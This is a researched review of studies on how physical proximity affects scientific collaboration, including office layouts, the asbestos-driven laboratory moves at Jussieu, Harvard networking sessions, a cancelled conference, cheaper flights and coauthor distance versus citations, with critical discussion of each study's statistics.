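This supports the idea behind Zwicky's walks past Lettvin's office, and it concerns new projects, not just conversation. But the paths came from building layouts, not from tracking people. Selection could also explain part of the result, because departments may have given neighbouring space to scientists with related interests. The study is stronger evidence than stories about one building, but weaker than a study that assigned offices at random would be.

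### What happened when companies removed the walls

*The Impact of the 'Open' Workspace on Human Collaboration* (Bernstein and Turban, 2018) tested whether removing the walls between colleagues leads them to talk more. It studied the headquarters of two large companies that replaced cubicles with open-plan offices. Fifty-two employees at the first company and 100 at the second wore electronic badges that detected face-to-face conversation. The researchers also collected records of electronic messages before and after each redesign.

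Face-to-face interaction fell by about 70% at both companies, and electronic communication increased. Bernstein and Turban suggest that people who lose privacy find other ways to get it, for instance by withdrawing from colleagues and messaging them instead of talking. People may also avoid starting a conversation that everyone nearby will hear.

Neither company had a comparison group that kept its old office, so other causes could explain some of the fall, though a change this large is hard to dismiss. The badges also didn't measure whether a discussion was valuable or distracting. Managers changed the office for these corporate employees, while Halle's linguists removed their own room dividers to hold discussions, which may be why their experiences were so different.

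Bernstein and Turban's result is compatible with the benefits of proximity that Emanuel and colleagues found. Emanuel and colleagues studied the distance between teammates, while Bernstein and Turban studied the removal of physical barriers, and an organisation can put people close together in offices with doors.

### Allen's advice on who should sit together

Only some pairs of people in an office can have neighbouring desks, so someone has to decide which pairs do. The following advice is based on Allen's ratings of each pair's interdependence and creative potential.

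| | Low creative potential | High creative potential |
|---|---|---|
| **High interdependence** | They will talk anyway, so they can sit apart | They will talk anyway, so nearby desks are less urgent |
| **Low interdependence** | They have little reason to talk, so they can sit apart | They probably won't meet otherwise, so seat them together |

Allen would seat a circuit designer next to a materials scientist on another project, although most managers would probably seat her next to the colleague who tests her circuits. The designer can't continue without the test results, so she will get them even if the tester sits at the far end of the building. She has no such reason to visit the materials scientist, who may know of a material that would make a different circuit possible.

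The weak point is the assumption that interdependent pairs will talk enough wherever they sit. The engineers Emanuel and colleagues studied had to review each other's code, yet they left fewer comments when they worked in separate buildings. The designer will get her test results, but she may not hear about a small anomaly that the tester would have mentioned across a desk. If such details matter to the project, seating the two together could be worth more than a chance of a new idea.

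Managers must also judge two people's creative potential before they have worked together, when there is little evidence. A manager who is confident about a particular pair could introduce them, which is easier than moving desks. Seating people nearby is more useful when the manager suspects that two groups could help each other but can't tell which members should meet. Catalini's study of the forced moves at Jussieu gives this some support, since the gains from co-location were larger for laboratories that were less alike.

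## How being nearby starts new collaborations

Catalini studied whether sharing a building causes laboratories to work together, using moves forced by asbestos removal at the Jussieu campus in Paris, home of the Université Pierre et Marie Curie. After the French government banned asbestos from public buildings, a public body cleared the campus one section at a time, starting in 1997. Laboratories had to move out, often at short notice and with little say over where they went. Five waves of moves over 17 years gave many of them new neighbours and separated them from old ones.

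### The moves at Jussieu

Catalini collected 39,527 publications from 1980 to 2010 and matched the addresses on them to laboratories and buildings. The campus is a grid of towers joined by corridor buildings, and he counted two laboratories as co-located if they shared a tower or corridor building. Laboratories were 170 metres apart on average and about 450 metres apart at most. During the removals, 383 pairs of laboratories came to share a building and 248 pairs stopped sharing one.

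His main outcome is whether two laboratories published at least one joint paper in a given year. In an average year only 0.4% of pairs did, and fewer than 2% of the 35,805 pairs ever did.

Simply comparing co-located pairs with other pairs would be misleading. Before the moves, co-located pairs were 2.75 times as likely to collaborate as other pairs. During the moves they were only 14% more likely, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Before 1997 the university had put related groups close together, so much of the earlier gap was probably due to neighbouring groups already being related, rather than to proximity itself.

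The 14% doesn't measure the effect of proximity either. The removals had just scattered many natural partners, who could go on writing papers together from different buildings, while some of the new neighbours had barely met. Catalini therefore compared each pair with its own earlier record, using this regression:

$$Y_{ijt} = \gamma_{ij} + \delta_t + \beta_1 \text{Together}_{ijt} + \beta_2 \text{Apart}_{ijt} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

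*Y* is 1 if laboratories *i* and *j* published together in year *t*, and 0 if they didn't. The term γ captures how often that pair tends to collaborate, and δ captures changes that affected the whole campus that year. "Together" is 1 once the moves have put the pair in the same building, and "Apart" is 1 once the moves have separated a pair that used to share one. The last term, ε, is whatever the other terms don't explain. This is difference-in-differences again, with many moves in different years instead of a single move.

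Catalini estimates β₁ at 1.48 percentage points a year, or 1.46 if the regression leaves out separation. He describes the 1.46 points as an increase in the likelihood of joint research "by 3.5 times". Allowing for rounding, 1.46 points is 3.5 times the average rate of 0.4%. An increase of that size makes a pair about 4.5 times as likely to collaborate, which is still slightly less than 2% a year. The multiple is less reliable than the percentage points because the 0.4% is an average for all pairs, not just those that moved.

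If all 383 pairs had shared a building at the same time, an increase of 1.46 points would have meant five or six more pairs publishing together each year. The 95% confidence interval, about 0.4 to 2.5 points, may be too narrow because Catalini's standard errors don't account for the same laboratory appearing in many pairs. Each of the 328 laboratories can belong to more than 300 pairs, so one that collaborates unusually often could affect many of them.

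The timing supports the view that proximity caused the collaborations. Catalini found that joint papers did not increase before the move, as they should have if influential laboratories had secured places beside partners they already planned to work with. The increase began two years or more after a pair became neighbours, and then grew gradually. Some of the delay must be the time needed to do and publish the research, so the pairs probably started talking much earlier.

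Catalini also knew which floor some of the laboratories were on. Sharing a floor had roughly twice the effect of sharing a building, which fits Allen's observation that people on different floors seldom talk.

### Laboratories that moved apart

Separation had no significant effect on collaboration. Catalini takes this as evidence that search costs, not execution costs, were the main obstacle at Jussieu.

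The result is too imprecise to show whether separation reduces joint work. In the regression above, the estimate for separation is an increase of 1 percentage point, with a confidence interval from −0.7 to +2.8. An alternative model that counts joint papers estimates a 36% fall, with an interval from a 66% fall to an 18% increase. The data are therefore compatible with a serious loss of joint work. As a group, the pairs that separated collaborated slightly less around the time of the move and then returned to their usual rate, though some pairs may not have recovered.

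Clancy adds that nobody at Jussieu moved further than across the campus. On Allen's curve, that distance is enough to end most regular technical conversation, but two people who want to meet can still do so in a few minutes. Clancy also describes a much harder test, a 2006 study by Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale of inventors who moved to another city. People in an inventor's old city still cited the inventor's new patents more often than people in other cities at a similar distance did. About 80% of the extra citations came from former co-inventors or people at the inventor's old organisation, who would have known the inventor personally.

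Those citations show that people kept up with an old colleague's work, but not that they kept working together. Clancy also cites a 2015 study by Freeman, Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff, which found that a strong majority of coauthors first met while they were near each other, as colleagues or as supervisor and student. This fits Catalini's account, in which proximity matters most at the start of a collaboration, but the study doesn't compare these coauthors with colleagues who met in the same way and never wrote anything together.

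### Which laboratories gained

If proximity helps by introducing people, it should help most when laboratories would otherwise not have heard of each other. Catalini tested this by splitting pairs of laboratories at the median similarity of their keywords before the moves. Among the less similar pairs, co-location increased the annual chance of a joint paper by 1.8 percentage points. Among the more similar pairs, whose members probably went to the same conferences anyway, the increase was 0.6 points and not statistically significant. When he measured similarity by the references the laboratories cited, the increases were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

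Catalini concludes that the less similar pairs drove the overall effect, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the effect itself. Both results for the less similar pairs are significant only at the 10% level, so if there were no effect, chance would produce an estimate at least this large up to one time in ten. The gap between the two keyword groups is 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 points if the groups are treated as independent. The gap could therefore easily be noise, and similar laboratories may have gained just as much.

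Separation may also have affected the two groups differently. Among pairs with similar keywords, it lowered the annual chance of a joint paper by 2 percentage points, again significant only at the 10% level. Catalini suggests that some projects between similar laboratories are barely worth doing, and partners drop them when meeting becomes less convenient. If so, the difficulty of working together mattered at Jussieu too, for people who had no trouble finding each other.

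### The quality of the joint papers

Catalini predicted that co-location produces more papers at both ends of the quality scale. To test this, he divided the joint papers into quarters by citation rank. The table shows the change in the number of joint papers per pair per year in each quarter, counting only years in which the pair published together.

| Citation rank | After co-location | After separation |
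|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +0.21 | −0.12 |
| Second quarter | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Third quarter | −0.39 | +0.37 |
| Highest quarter | +0.43 | −0.34 |

The results are roughly what he predicted, with both highly cited and little-cited papers increasing after co-location and decreasing after separation. But only the two figures for the most-cited quarter are significant at the 5% level, and the increase in little-cited papers is about the size of its standard error. There is therefore reasonable evidence that neighbours write more excellent papers but poor evidence that they also write more weak ones, partly because the weakest projects never reach a journal.

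These results also come from a narrower set of laboratories than the main result. The analysis compares each pair of laboratories only with itself and leaves out years without a joint paper, so a pair can affect the estimate only if it published together both while the two laboratories were neighbours and while they were not. A pair that first collaborated after the move, and stayed in the same building, has no earlier joint papers to compare with. The table is evidence that proximity improved some existing partnerships, but it doesn't show whether the new ones were good.

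The same limit applies to Catalini's finding about the most successful papers. Among pairs with dissimilar keywords, the most-cited joint paper of the year received about 40 more citations after co-location and 36 fewer after separation. The changes were not significant among pairs with similar keywords. He suggests that laboratories from separate communities have more to teach each other. But citation counts are very uneven, and one pair's papers from a single year collected 2,058 citations, so a few highly cited papers could strongly affect these averages.

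### What neighbours read

Sharing a building also changed the work that laboratories did separately. Catalini scored how similar laboratories' references were, excluding joint papers, and the average was 0.17 out of a possible 1. Five or more years after laboratories became neighbours, their references were 20% more similar. The laboratories also used more of the same keywords and were more likely to publish in a journal that was new to them but familiar to their neighbour.

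Similarity in references and the number of joint papers both started to increase about two years after the move. The increase in similarity became statistically detectable well before the increase in joint papers, so at least some of the influence must have come from conversation rather than from writing together.

When the moves separated two laboratories, the references they cited gradually diverged. In the two years before they parted, these pairs had more references in common than the comparison pairs. Their joint papers, however, didn't clearly decline. Two groups can keep a project going from different buildings, but they apparently stop picking up each other's reading once they stop running into each other. Catalini sees a possible benefit, because laboratories that have drifted apart may have more new ideas to offer each other later.

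### Fewer partners elsewhere on campus

Although new neighbours collaborated more, collaboration between laboratories across the campus didn't increase overall. While a laboratory was away from its original location, other Jussieu laboratories' share of the campus addresses on its papers fell by 2.1 percentage points. The share from laboratories in its own building rose by 1.55 points, but the share from those in other buildings fell by 3.65.

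Most of the drop was in collaboration between laboratories that had not worked together before. Collaboration with new partners in the same building rose by 1.25 points, while collaboration with new partners elsewhere on campus fell by 3 points. The relocated laboratories also had a smaller share of international coauthors.

One explanation is that researchers have limited time, so a project with a new neighbour replaces one with somebody else. Catalini suggests that the moves gave laboratories worse neighbours than they would have picked, so they did more of their work alone. In either case, an organisation that moves two groups together and counts only their joint papers will overestimate what it has gained. Jussieu's losses were small for each of the thousands of other pairs, so they hardly distort the estimated gain of 1.46 points for each pair brought together, but they could cancel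 that gain for the campus as a whole.

These figures are shares, though, and the relocated laboratories published about 11 more papers a year than laboratories that hadn't yet moved or had already returned. The number of papers they wrote with other laboratories may therefore have held steady or even grown. One scientist estimated that the moves delayed their work by a year over a decade, while a theorist lost about a week. This part of the study is also only descriptive, because it compares whole laboratories at different times and can't separate the effect of new neighbours from that of new rooms or equipment.

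### Ninety minutes at Harvard

Boudreau and colleagues tried a much cheaper way to introduce researchers than moving their laboratories. They worked at Harvard Medical School, where the university was offering up to 15 grants of $50,000 for new medical uses of advanced imaging. To apply, researchers had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. On each evening, the organisers randomly divided them among four rooms of about 30 to 40 people.

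Each researcher had a poster explaining what they wanted to find out, why it mattered, and what they needed for the research to succeed. For 45 minutes half the people in the room stood by their posters while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Applications were due about five weeks later.

Of the 19,962 pairs who attended on the same evening but in different rooms, 33 (roughly 0.16%) applied for a grant together, compared with 19 (0.28%) of the 6,702 pairs who had been in the same room. That is a difference of 0.12 percentage points, or an increase of about 75%. At the lower rate, 11 of the 19 pairs would have applied together anyway, so sharing a room produced about eight extra pairs of applicants.

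The size of the effect is uncertain because there were so few applications. Boudreau and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 112%, and in their main regressions the effect is significant only at the 10% level. Still, it is surprising that 90 minutes had a measurable effect. Pairs in different rooms heard the same introduction, could mix during the break, and later received a booklet with everybody's poster and contact details. All of them worked for Harvard or its hospitals, which already had a searchable online directory of researchers. The extra applications therefore came from something the booklet and directory didn't provide.

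The sessions helped people who already had a lot in common. Of the 19 same-room pairs who applied together, 11 worked in the same clinical area, such as neurology or oncology, compared with 9 of the 33 pairs from different rooms. Among pairs from different clinical areas, about 0.14% applied together, whether or not they had shared a room.

This looks like the opposite of the Jussieu result, where the gain seemed to come from laboratories with little in common. But the two studies define similarity differently. Everybody at the Harvard event was interested in medical imaging, so even a cardiologist and a cancer specialist shared a good deal. The short deadline may also have favoured people who could understand each other's ideas at once. Since both contrasts depend on small numbers, one of them may be due to chance.

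The experiment produced more joint applications, and reviewers gave similar scores to those from same-room and different-room pairs.

### The same researchers six years later

In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane and colleagues followed 306 of the same researchers, those with usable electronic badge data, and counted the papers each pair published together from 2013 to 2018.

Sharing a room had no detectable effect, on average, on the number of papers a pair published together. Pairs averaged 0.031 joint papers over the six years, and the estimated effect of sharing a room was −0.007, with a confidence interval from about −0.035 to +0.021. A moderate benefit is still possible, but the study provides no evidence that the extra applications led to more papers overall.

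Lane and colleagues estimate that a conversation led to 1.2 additional joint papers for pairs whose clinical areas partly overlapped, for instance when one person's project combined neurology with endocrinology and the other's was in neurology alone. For pairs in exactly the same area, they estimate that a conversation led to about one fewer joint paper. For pairs with no overlap, it made almost no difference.

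The estimate of 1.2 papers has attracted attention for its size, but the evidence for it is thin. Only about 300 of the 15,817 pairs (1.9%) had a partial overlap, and only around a quarter of all pairs had shared a room. The confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.6 papers, which includes zero.

The method also exaggerates small differences. Because people choose whom to talk to, the researchers used the random room assignment rather than comparing pairs who talked with pairs who didn't. Sharing a room increased the chance of a recorded conversation by about 13 percentage points. If we attribute the whole effect of the room to these extra conversations, the effect of one conversation is the effect of the room divided by 0.13, or nearly eight times as large. For pairs in the same clinical area, sharing a room was associated with 0.127 fewer papers, which becomes 0.98 fewer papers for each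 conversation. Any noise in the 0.127 estimate grows by the same factor.

According to the model, researchers in the same clinical area who talked went on to cite each other −2.2 times on average, down from 0.9. Lane and colleagues interpret the fall as rivalry, since people who discover that they are working on the same problem may prefer not to credit each other. That is possible, but the size of the estimate can't be right, because citation counts can't be negative.

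The evidence that people learned from each other is somewhat firmer. The researchers used the subject keywords that librarians assign to medical papers, and counted how many of one person's old keywords turned up in the other's new papers. For pairs who already shared a moderate number of keywords, a conversation nearly doubled this measure, from 4.1% to 7.7%, or about six new keywords per scientist. It made little difference for pairs who shared very few keywords or a great many.

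Lane and colleagues argue that people who need a partner quickly turn to those in their own speciality, but that over several years the more rewarding partners are people who bring something different. This would explain why the results for applications and papers differ, though one can usually find such an explanation when two sets of noisy results disagree.

*A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* found only modest evidence of benefit from a longer meeting. It tested five-day "Innovation Labs", intensive workshops for early-career medical researchers from different disciplines. Workshop participants reported more grants than the control group, but only in one of the analyses, and the loss of more people from the control group may have biased that analysis in the workshop's favour. The participants also formed 12 new teams, seven of which won pilot funding from the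 organisers, and most of them rated the workshop highly, which would usually count as success for such an event.

### A cancelled conference and cheaper flights

In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting with less than 48 hours' notice. The meeting usually attracts about 3,000 academics from more than 700 institutions. Campos, de Leon and McQuillin (2017), in *Lost in the storm*, used the cancellation to estimate how many collaborations a conference creates. Their approach avoids the selection problem in most studies of conferences, because the participants had already decided to come.

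The study compared the joint papers of people due to attend the cancelled meeting with those of people at a rival conference, held by the Midwest Political Science Association, between 2009 and 2012. The data covered more than 17,000 attendees. According to Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm*, the academics due to attend the cancelled meeting were expected to produce 624 joint papers but published only 548. The missing 76 papers are 12% of the expected total, or about one for every 40 people who would normally attend.

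The loss was greatest among academics who worked far apart on closely related topics. Such people would benefit from knowing each other but have few other chances to meet. This result is closer to that of the Harvard applications, where shared specialities helped, than to that of Jussieu. The count doesn't show whether the academics wrote other papers instead, alone or with colleagues at their own institutions, so political science may have lost fewer than 76 papers.

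Cheaper travel had a larger effect. *How Do Travel Costs Shape Collaboration?* (Catalini, Fons-Rosen and Gaulé, 2020) studied the new US routes that Southwest Airlines, a low-cost carrier, opened between 1993 and 2012. Collaboration between chemists at either end of a new route increased by about 50%, according to NBER's *More Affordable Travel Alters Chemistry of Collaborations* (2018). The research paper's abstract gives a range of 30% to 110%, depending on the analysis.

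Airlines don't choose routes at random, so Southwest might have expanded into cities whose universities were growing, where collaboration could have increased even without cheap flights. Catalini and colleagues report that their result held up in several tests for false effects of this kind. They also checked it in a broader set of publications and in mathematics, where people seldom need to travel to use special equipment.

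When fares fell, chemists started more high-quality and novel projects, not just marginal ones that had become worthwhile at the lower price. They also started more projects that combined skills from different branches of chemistry or relied on specialised equipment. An earlier version of the study, *Did Cheaper Flights Change the Direction of Science?*, found that younger scientists, and those more productive than their colleagues at home, responded most. Younger scientists have less money to pay full fare, and those who are more productive than their colleagues have more reason to look for collaborators elsewhere.

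Cheap flights help people find partners and help existing partners visit each other, so the study can't separate search costs from execution costs the way the moves at Jussieu did. It does show that the cost of meeting can reduce joint work between people who are far apart. Separated partners at Jussieu only had to walk across campus, so the apparent ease with which they kept working together is a poor guide to what happens when one of them moves to another city, particularly if nobody pays for the flights.

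### A short meeting compared with a shared building

| Study | Contact | Outcome | Usual level | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalini | Same building, often for years | Two laboratories publish together in a given year | 0.4% | +1.46 points |
| Boudreau and colleagues | Same room for 90 minutes | Two people apply for a grant together | 0.16% | +0.12 points |
| *Engineering serendipity* | Same room for 90 minutes | Joint papers per pair over six years | 0.031 | No clear change |
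| Campos and colleagues | A conference that didn't take place | Joint papers by all those due to attend | 624 | −76 |
| Catalini and colleagues | Cheaper flights | Collaborations between chemists at either end | Not comparable | About +50% |

The first two rows are not directly comparable, because the figure for a shared building is per pair of laboratories and the figure for an evening is per pair of people. The building's figure is 12 times as large, and it applies every year, but each laboratory contains many people. Two laboratories with ten researchers each form 100 pairs of people. If one of those pairs is responsible for the joint paper, 1.46 points for the laboratories is about 0.015 points for each pair of people. On that basis, a shared building would need eight years to match a single evening at Harvard.

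Neither calculation is a fair comparison, because the outcomes are so different. A joint paper can take years of work, while a grant application takes a few weeks. The Harvard researchers had also come to look for funding, whereas researchers in the Jussieu laboratories wanted to stay where they were. The comparison groups differ too. Pairs in different rooms at Harvard had attended the same event, so the experiment measures the added effect of a conversation there, not the effect of attending.

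The studies agree more on how each form of contact helps. A short meeting can bring together people who were ready to collaborate but hadn't found each other. It works best when they have a reason to act quickly, such as a deadline, or few other chances to meet, as with the political scientists who worked far apart. Its effect on finished work is less certain. Cancelling the conference led political scientists to write fewer joint papers, but the Harvard sessions produced no detectable increase in them.

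Working near the same people for years seems to have benefits beyond introductions. At Jussieu, laboratories that shared a building came to read more of the same literature, and pairs that already worked together wrote more highly cited papers. Both changes reversed after the laboratories were separated. Occasional visits might keep a collaboration going without preserving these other benefits.

It is unclear how long people need to share a building before they start collaborating. Joint papers at Jussieu appeared only after two years, but the conversations that led to them could have happened in the first month, with the rest of the time spent on experiments and peer review. In that case, a residency of a few months could start most of the same projects, but it would start very few if trust and shared knowledge had to build up first. None of these studies can settle this, because none varied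 the length of contact while keeping the people and the outcome measured the same.

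## Distance between coauthors and citations to their papers

Researchers who share a building start more joint projects, but a funder also wants to know whether the resulting papers are better. Lee, Brownstein and colleagues (2010), in *Does Collocation Inform the Impact of Collaboration?*, found that biomedical papers from Harvard got more citations when the first and last authors worked physically closer together. Other studies have found more citations for papers whose authors work at different universities. Both findings come from comparing finished papers, so they also depend on who chose to work with whom.

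### Locating the authors of 35,000 papers

The Harvard study grew out of a 2005 disagreement over office layout between Isaac Kohane, who ran a research centre at Harvard Medical School, and Richard Mills, Harvard's dean of administration. Kohane felt strongly that closeness mattered but had no hard evidence, according to a Nature News article that Garfield forwarded to a mailing list (*physical distance between researchers influences the citedness of their papers*, 2010). Mills later became a coauthor of the study.

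Publication records gave only each author's institution, so fifteen undergraduates used floor plans, staff directories and visits on foot to find the offices and laboratories of 7,300 Harvard authors, as Harvard Magazine's *"Water cooler" effect may improve scientific research* (2011) describes. They recorded each author's map position and floor for the year of publication. Lee and colleagues used these locations to calculate the distance between each pair of coauthors on a paper.

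The data cover about 35,000 articles in 2,000 journals, probably from 1999 to 2003. Those years appear in the paper's methods section, which describes how the researchers assembled the articles, and in both Harvard Magazine and Nature News. The paper's abstract gives 1993 to 2003, and Harvard Gazette's *Nearer, better* gives 1998 to 2003.

Most Harvard coauthors worked within 200 metres of each other. The other distances cluster because Harvard's authors worked mainly at four sites, up to 12 kilometres apart. Two authors several kilometres apart were therefore almost always at different sites, often with different employers, so the effect of distance can't be separated in these data from the effect of working for different hospitals.

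### How citations changed with distance

Lee and colleagues compared papers whose first and last authors worked in the same building, in the same city, or in different cities. Average citations fell at each step. They also fell with distance on three finer scales, which ran to 100 metres, 1 kilometre and 1,000 kilometres. The paper graphs these averages but doesn't list the values. The only widely quoted figure comes from the Harvard Gazette, which reported that papers by up to four authors in the same building were cited 45% more than papers by authors in different buildings. Those different buildings could be across a street from each other or on different continents.

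In a *New Yorker* article quoted in Mind Hacks' *Group sync* (2012), Jonah Lehrer wrote that scientists within ten metres of each other consistently produced the best research. The paper's text mentions no ten-metre threshold, and the difference it reports is in averages, which doesn't mean that nearby authors consistently did better.

Nor did the trend hold for coauthors in general. It appeared for first and last authors, but not for pairs that included a middle author. This contrast is less solid than it sounds, because large teams contain so many pairs. A paper with *n* authors has one first–last pair, but the number of pairs of middle authors is

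$$\frac{(n-2)(n-3)}{2}$$

A paper with 100 authors has 4,753 pairs of middle authors. (Lee and colleagues give roughly 10,000, which counts each pair twice.) If the paper has 50 citations, that number enters the first–last average once and the middle-author average 4,753 times, so a few huge projects can dominate the middle-author average.

Lee and colleagues therefore trusted only two of their comparisons, those for first and last authors and for middle authors on papers with at most four authors. The second comparison uses only four-author papers, because papers with fewer authors don't have two middle authors, and it showed no obvious trend.

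Similarly, among 87 buildings, those with a larger share of papers whose first and last authors both worked there tended to have more citations per paper. The rank correlation was 0.50, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. But buildings may differ on both measures because they house different fields, such as cell biology and surgery, which have different habits of collaboration and citation.

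### Supervision, laboratories and floor space

In biomedicine, the first author is typically a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who did most of the work, and the last author is a senior scientist who organised it. The two often belong to the same laboratory, so the distance between them is often the distance between a junior researcher and their supervisor, rather than between colleagues who might have met by chance.

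Closer supervision could improve a paper. A supervisor who walks past the bench every day may notice a faulty control that one across the city might not hear about until the monthly meeting. This would be a real benefit of proximity, and it would explain why only the distance between first and last authors seemed to matter. It would support seating students near their supervisors, as Lee and colleagues suggest, but would be weak evidence about whether independent research groups should share a building.

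Alternatively, the distance between coauthors may only reflect whether a project stayed inside one laboratory. Lee and colleagues suggest that investigators may prefer to keep their most promising projects among close associates, in which case the promise of the project would determine the distance. This could also explain the decline in citations over the first 100 metres, which occurs within buildings, because two people on different floors may belong to different laboratories.

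Successful groups may also be better at getting adjoining rooms. Kohane told the Gazette that researchers "know what they're doing when they fight for contiguous space". If the most cited groups usually get that space, proximity and citations will be correlated even if proximity has no effect on citations. The invented example below has two laboratories with 100 papers each.

| Invented data | Papers, same building | Papers, different buildings | Average citations, wherever the authors sit |
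|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known laboratory with adjoining rooms | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| Lesser-known laboratory with scattered rooms | 20 | 80 | 20 |

Neither laboratory gains anything from having the authors in one building. Yet papers whose authors share a building average 36 citations, and the others average 24. That 50% difference is slightly larger than the Harvard figure.

The lack of a trend for middle authors is some evidence against this explanation. If compact space were only a sign of a successful group, middle authors from that group should also sit close together on its highly cited papers. But middle authors often come from elsewhere to contribute a technique or samples, so their location may reveal little about the group. Comparing papers with the same last author would be a better test, because it would hold the laboratory's reputation roughly constant. Lee and colleagues divided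 papers by number of authors but did not report this comparison.

### Why papers from two universities get more citations

*Multi-University Research Teams* (Jones, Wuchty and Uzzi, 2008) seems to contradict the Harvard result. It covers 4.2 million papers from 662 US universities between 1975 and 2005. Over those years, the share of science and engineering papers with authors at more than one university quadrupled to 32.8%.

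They estimated the chance that a paper from 1995 onwards received above-average citations, allowing for its subfield, team size and year. The table shows how that chance changed when the authors came from two universities instead of one. For the ranked groups, both universities belong to the same group.

| Universities | Science and engineering: one university | Change with two | Social sciences: one university | Change with two |
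|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 32.7% | +2.9 points | 34.1% | +5.8 points |
| Top 5% | 37.2% | +6.2 points | 40.6% | +11.7 points |
| Below the top 20% | 23.5% | Slightly negative | 22.9% | No advantage |

Jones and colleagues give the example that a paper by two Harvard authors tends to be cited less than a paper by one author at Harvard and one at Stanford. They think this may challenge the claim that working at the same university brings decisive advantages through easier communication and chance conversation.

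However, the same paper can count as evidence for both findings. Suppose the first and last authors are a student and her supervisor who share a corridor at Harvard, and the middle author is a statistician at Stanford. Lee and colleagues would record a short distance between first and last authors, while Jones and colleagues would record a collaboration between two universities. Whether coauthors share a university is also a poor measure of the distance between them. Harvard and MIT are neighbours, whereas colleagues at one university may work at hospitals on opposite sides of a city.

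Choice of partner could account for much of the citation advantage of papers by distant coauthors, even if distance makes each paper worse. Suppose potential partners' suitability for a project is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The best of *n* partners then scores 100 × *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. The best of five candidates in a researcher's building would score about 83 on average, and the best of 50 at other universities about 98. If distance lowers the quality of the joint paper by 10 points, the remote partnership still scores higher, at 88.

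The differences between universities fit this explanation. The citation advantage of collaborating across universities shrinks as rank falls, and below the top 20% it disappears or turns slightly negative. If crossing a university boundary were useful in itself, universities of every rank should gain about equally. When universities of different rank work together, their papers' citations usually fall between the levels each achieves alone, closer to the higher-ranked university's. Collaborations between two universities in the top 5% were also more common than random matching would produce, by 14% in science and engineering and 27% in the social sciences.

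University rank is only a crude guide to individual researchers. Jones and colleagues didn't adjust for each author's earlier record, so their results can't show how much of the 6.2 points comes from choosing better partners. Some of it may come from sharing expertise or equipment that one university has and the other lacks. Some may come from publicity, since colleagues at both universities hear about the paper early and may cite it. Lin, Frey and Wu also find that citations rise with the distance between coauthors, so the Harvard pattern doesn't hold everywhere.

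### Funded projects that crossed universities

Failed projects rarely produce papers, so citation studies mostly miss them. Studies that start from funded projects can include them, and their results are less favourable to long-distance collaboration. Cummings and Kiesler's 2005 paper, summarised in NESCent's *Selected Papers on The Science of Science*, covered 62 collaborations that the US National Science Foundation supported in 1998 and 1999. Projects with lead investigators from more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer positive outcomes. Projects that spanned more disciplines reported as many positive outcomes as those that spanned fewer.

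The trouble in these projects came with additional universities, not with working across disciplines, which is often thought to be the hard part. Bringing the distant researchers together in person helped only slightly.

Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, studied 491 projects from the same funder. Projects did better if the investigators divided responsibility for tasks and shared knowledge with one another. The outcomes included new knowledge, new tools and student training, and citation counts largely miss the last two. This association doesn't prove that better coordination caused the success, because members of a project that is going well also have more results to share and more reason to meet.

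Drawing on earlier research, including Allen's, *Collaborative Dynamics of Distributed Science Teams* (Cummings, 2010) lists ways that distance may hinder collaboration: less informal communication, less shared understanding, less awareness of what others are doing, and more delays, misunderstandings and local distractions. Someone who doesn't know that a colleague has fallen behind can't adjust their own work, and a written division of tasks helps only if people notice when it has gone out of date.

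Besides distance, these projects have to deal with differences between universities in teaching schedules, promotion criteria and the journals they value. Cummings was still studying how such differences affect coordination. A project between Harvard and MIT would face many of them even though the two universities are close together. The reports of success also come from people who worked on the projects, so they may partly reflect how pleasant the collaboration was.

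### What relocations at MIT add

Two studies of MIT help interpret the citation results, although they measure how often neighbours write together, not how often they are cited. *An exploration of collaborative scientific production at MIT through spatial organization* (Claudel, Massaro and colleagues, 2017) analysed 40,358 papers and 2,350 patents by MIT faculty from 2004 to 2014. Faculty were less likely to collaborate the farther apart they worked, including with people in other departments. Campus Technology's *MIT Research* (2017) reports that people in the same workspace were more than twice as likely to collaborate on patents as people 400 metres apart, and that the likelihood halved again only at 1,600 metres.

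The researchers fitted an exponential curve, on which the likelihood falls by the same factor with every additional 400 metres. If it halves over the first 400 metres, it should fall to one sixteenth of its starting value by 1,600 metres. In the reported figures it is still nearly a quarter, so the decline seems to slow with distance, as it does on the Allen curve. Their measure also treats two people on the same floor of a building as zero distance apart, so it can't test the first 50 metres, where Allen found the steepest fall.

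In *Spatial proximity matters*, Salazar Miranda and Claudel (2021) used renovations and new buildings that moved MIT researchers between 2005 and 2015 to study how sharing a building affects collaboration. They followed 961 researchers, or 449,055 pairs. Pairs in the same building wrote 1.77 more papers per hundred pairs each year than pairs in different buildings. Comparing each pair with its own record before and after a move shrank the difference to 0.79. Allowing for how much the pair had written together the year before reduced the immediate effect to 0.38.

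More than half of the original difference therefore disappeared when the study followed the same pairs over time. That fraction can't be applied to citations at Harvard, but it shows how misleading a comparison between neighbours and everyone else can be. The remaining effect looks real, because collaboration didn't rise before the moves and the standard errors allow for the same researcher appearing in many pairs, which Catalini's did not. The gain took time, as it did at Jussieu, reaching 2.7 papers per hundred pairs in the third year before settling at about 1.85.

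The gain was larger for researchers in the same field, the reverse of what Catalini found at Jussieu. Salazar Miranda and Claudel looked at each building separately, so they can't tell whether new neighbours wrote fewer papers with people elsewhere on campus.

These extra papers complicate any comparison of average citations. Suppose two researchers in different buildings would write one joint paper, which would receive 30 citations. As neighbours, they would write that paper and a smaller one that receives 10. Their average would fall from 30 to 20, although their total would rise to 40. Proximity can lower the average quality of joint papers without making any of them worse. Catalini found that highly cited joint papers became more common after laboratories at Jussieu moved together, which suggests that the extra papers neighbours write are not all minor.

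### From average citations to a single project

Whether two people should move closer together depends on how their project would go in each place. Comparing average citations for papers by nearby and distant coauthors doesn't show this when different people wrote the two sets of papers. Averages also don't show how the benefit is spread across papers. If 100 papers had 10 citations each and one of them rose to 460, the average would rise 45%, to 14.5, but the other 99 would have no more citations than before.

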